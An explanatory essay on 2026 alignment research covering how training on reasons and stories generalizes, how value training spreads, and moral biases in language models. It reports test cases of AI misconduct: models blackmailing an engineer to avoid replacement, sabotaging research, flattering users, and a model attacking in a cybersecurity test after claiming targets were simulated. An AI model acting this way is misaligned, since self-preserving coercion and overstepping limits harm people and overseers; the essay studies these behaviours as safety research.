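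Training on good traits can have bad side effects too. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic led them to make more errors and flatter users more.

### Training on reasons

Good conduct can also carry over to new situations, and Anthropic has tested what helps it do so. In its tests, a model pursuing a goal at a fictional company discovers that it could succeed, or avoid being replaced, by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

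In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer report on this research, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples, then measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
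|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The assistant faces a similar dilemma and acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| It also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| It advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples are the best evidence of generalization because they resemble the test least. In those examples, the user has to decide what to do and the model only gives advice, whereas in the test the model acts on its own. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misconduct.

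Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in a test for blackmail. The model's blackmail rate on the test was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations if the test closely resembles its training.

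Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their experiments support this, but the examples may have differed in other ways. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of 1%. But rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and the tests cover a limited set of situations. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.

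### Documents about well-behaved AI

Models might also learn good conduct from text that describes it. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good outputs.

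OpenAI had less success with a similar method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, found that models behaved better if their early training included many texts about well-behaved AI. In March 2026, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of this idea on a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. Midtraining takes place after a model has learned to predict ordinary text and before developers train it for particular tasks. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AI systems chose the right action, another on 230,000 in which they chose the wrong one, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

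The results depended on how closely the test resembled the documents:

- **Multiple-choice questions about similar situations.** The copy that had read about good conduct did best, and the one that had read about bad conduct did worst.
- **Conversations.** The copies that had read about good and bad conduct scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third copy.
- **Tasks the model carries out by itself.** The three copies did not differ significantly on average.

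If documents about bad conduct improve a model's behavior as much as documents about good conduct, the benefit probably doesn't come from imitating the AI systems in them. OpenAI suggests that both sets made alignment more prominent to the model. This could also explain part of the gain from Anthropic's stories, since Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on the stories with models that were not. But OpenAI tested only one collection of documents and left out the safety training that would normally follow, so its result doesn't show that the method fails in general.

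Documents may affect a model's values more when other training follows. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read different descriptions of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on the same examples of good conduct. The models could end up with different values, depending on the explanation they had already learned.

Developers can also reward good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behavior improved on dozens of tests outside the areas used in training. The news site The Decoder reports that results on health tests improved even when the training contained no health or science data. The training also made the good traits more resistant to later fine-tuning on harmful examples.

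### Predicting which values will spread

Ideally, developers would know before training how a new value will affect a model's other values. Liu and colleagues studied this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and four freely available models from the Olmo and Qwen families. They trained each copy of a model to follow one value, then gave the copies scenarios in which two values conflicted.

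Suppose a model follows some second value in a share a of the relevant scenarios before training on the first value, and in a share b afterward. If the share rises, the score for how far the training spreads is

(b − a) / (1 − a).

A rise from 40% to 70% scores 0.5, because training on one value closed half of the other value's gap to 100%. If the share falls from a to b, the score is (b − a) / a, which is negative.

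Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these scores from how similar the values were. Similarity between the written descriptions barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the network's internal activity when it applied the values predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest correlation a measure of this kind could have reached was about 0.89. Developers therefore can't assume that training on one principle will promote another just because the two sound alike.

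In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model's later replies followed the values again. Models were more likely to return to their values if the network represented the six values as similar (a correlation of 0.43). Both correlations leave most of the variation unexplained, and the largest model had about 32 billion weights, probably far fewer than leading commercial systems.

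### Do models share human moral biases?

Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up human biases as well as human values. The evidence on whether they pick up biases about numbers is indirect. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5 nano, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4o mini, to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. For the nine models that had training beyond text prediction, the ratings grew as a power of the amount, the same kind of formula as the one for helping n people, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. At 0.37, a gain ten times as large gets a rating only 2.3 times as high, and at 0.01 the rating rises by 2%.

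The usual human estimate is 0.88, but it comes from people's choices rather than ratings. The models also rated each sum separately, which can hide differences between sums, as it can when people do the rating. The outcomes were sums of money, so the experiment can't show whether these models neglect the number of victims.

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports that language models show an identifiable victim effect, and that alignment training and reasoning amplify it. This is surprising because large replications have found almost no such effect in people. The models may have learned it from the many texts that describe it as a fact about human nature, in which case they are reproducing people's claims about themselves rather than their behavior.

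Models can also exaggerate human tendencies. People tend to judge someone as more moral if that person has been wronged. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), victim status raised DeepSeek V3.1's morality ratings by 0.5 points on a nine-point scale, close to the human result. The increase was 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.4 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

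Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored doing nothing in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models were also biased toward answering "no", so their advice could change when the same question was worded the other way around. The bias probably came from the fine-tuning that turns models into chatbots, which suggests it isn't simply copied from human writing.

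But models don't always exaggerate in the direction of caution. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm. Emphasizing the consequences changed people's answers moderately but completely reversed those of some of the larger commercial models. On assisted death, emphasizing the patient's agony changed people's answers but had no effect on most models, probably because of their safety training.

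The most widely reported bias is in how models value lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then used the choices to calculate how many lives from one group a model would trade for a life from another. The online magazine Pirate Wires reports that GPT-4o valued a Nigerian life roughly 20 times as much as an American one. If this were a stable value, it would be the opposite of most Americans' favoritism toward their compatriots.

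However, these ratios depend heavily on the wording. With the original method, GPT-4o seemed to value one atheist's life as much as 5.9 Christian lives. The ratio fell to 1.4 when the question stated who would die as well as who would be saved. When GPT-4o could give a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives in different countries equally. The original method may therefore have made slight leanings look like firm preferences.

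Newer models can predict some human preferences well. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, perhaps because individual tastes vary and the model's answers are closer to the average. But the study did not examine how people treat others.

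### Judging an act and committing it

Asking a model about its values may reveal little about how it acts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AI Security Institute study (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), examined replays of a cybersecurity test from July 2026. In these replays, Claude Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

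People also fail to live by their stated principles. Singer's students accepted duties to distant strangers but did less than they thought they should. Doing more would have meant giving up money or comfort, and most of them presumably knew they were falling short. Mythos 5 had no comparable sacrifice to make, and during the task it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only simulated. It may have acted on a different belief about the situation from the one it expressed when asked, whereas a student who keeps the money usually still believes the distant child is real.
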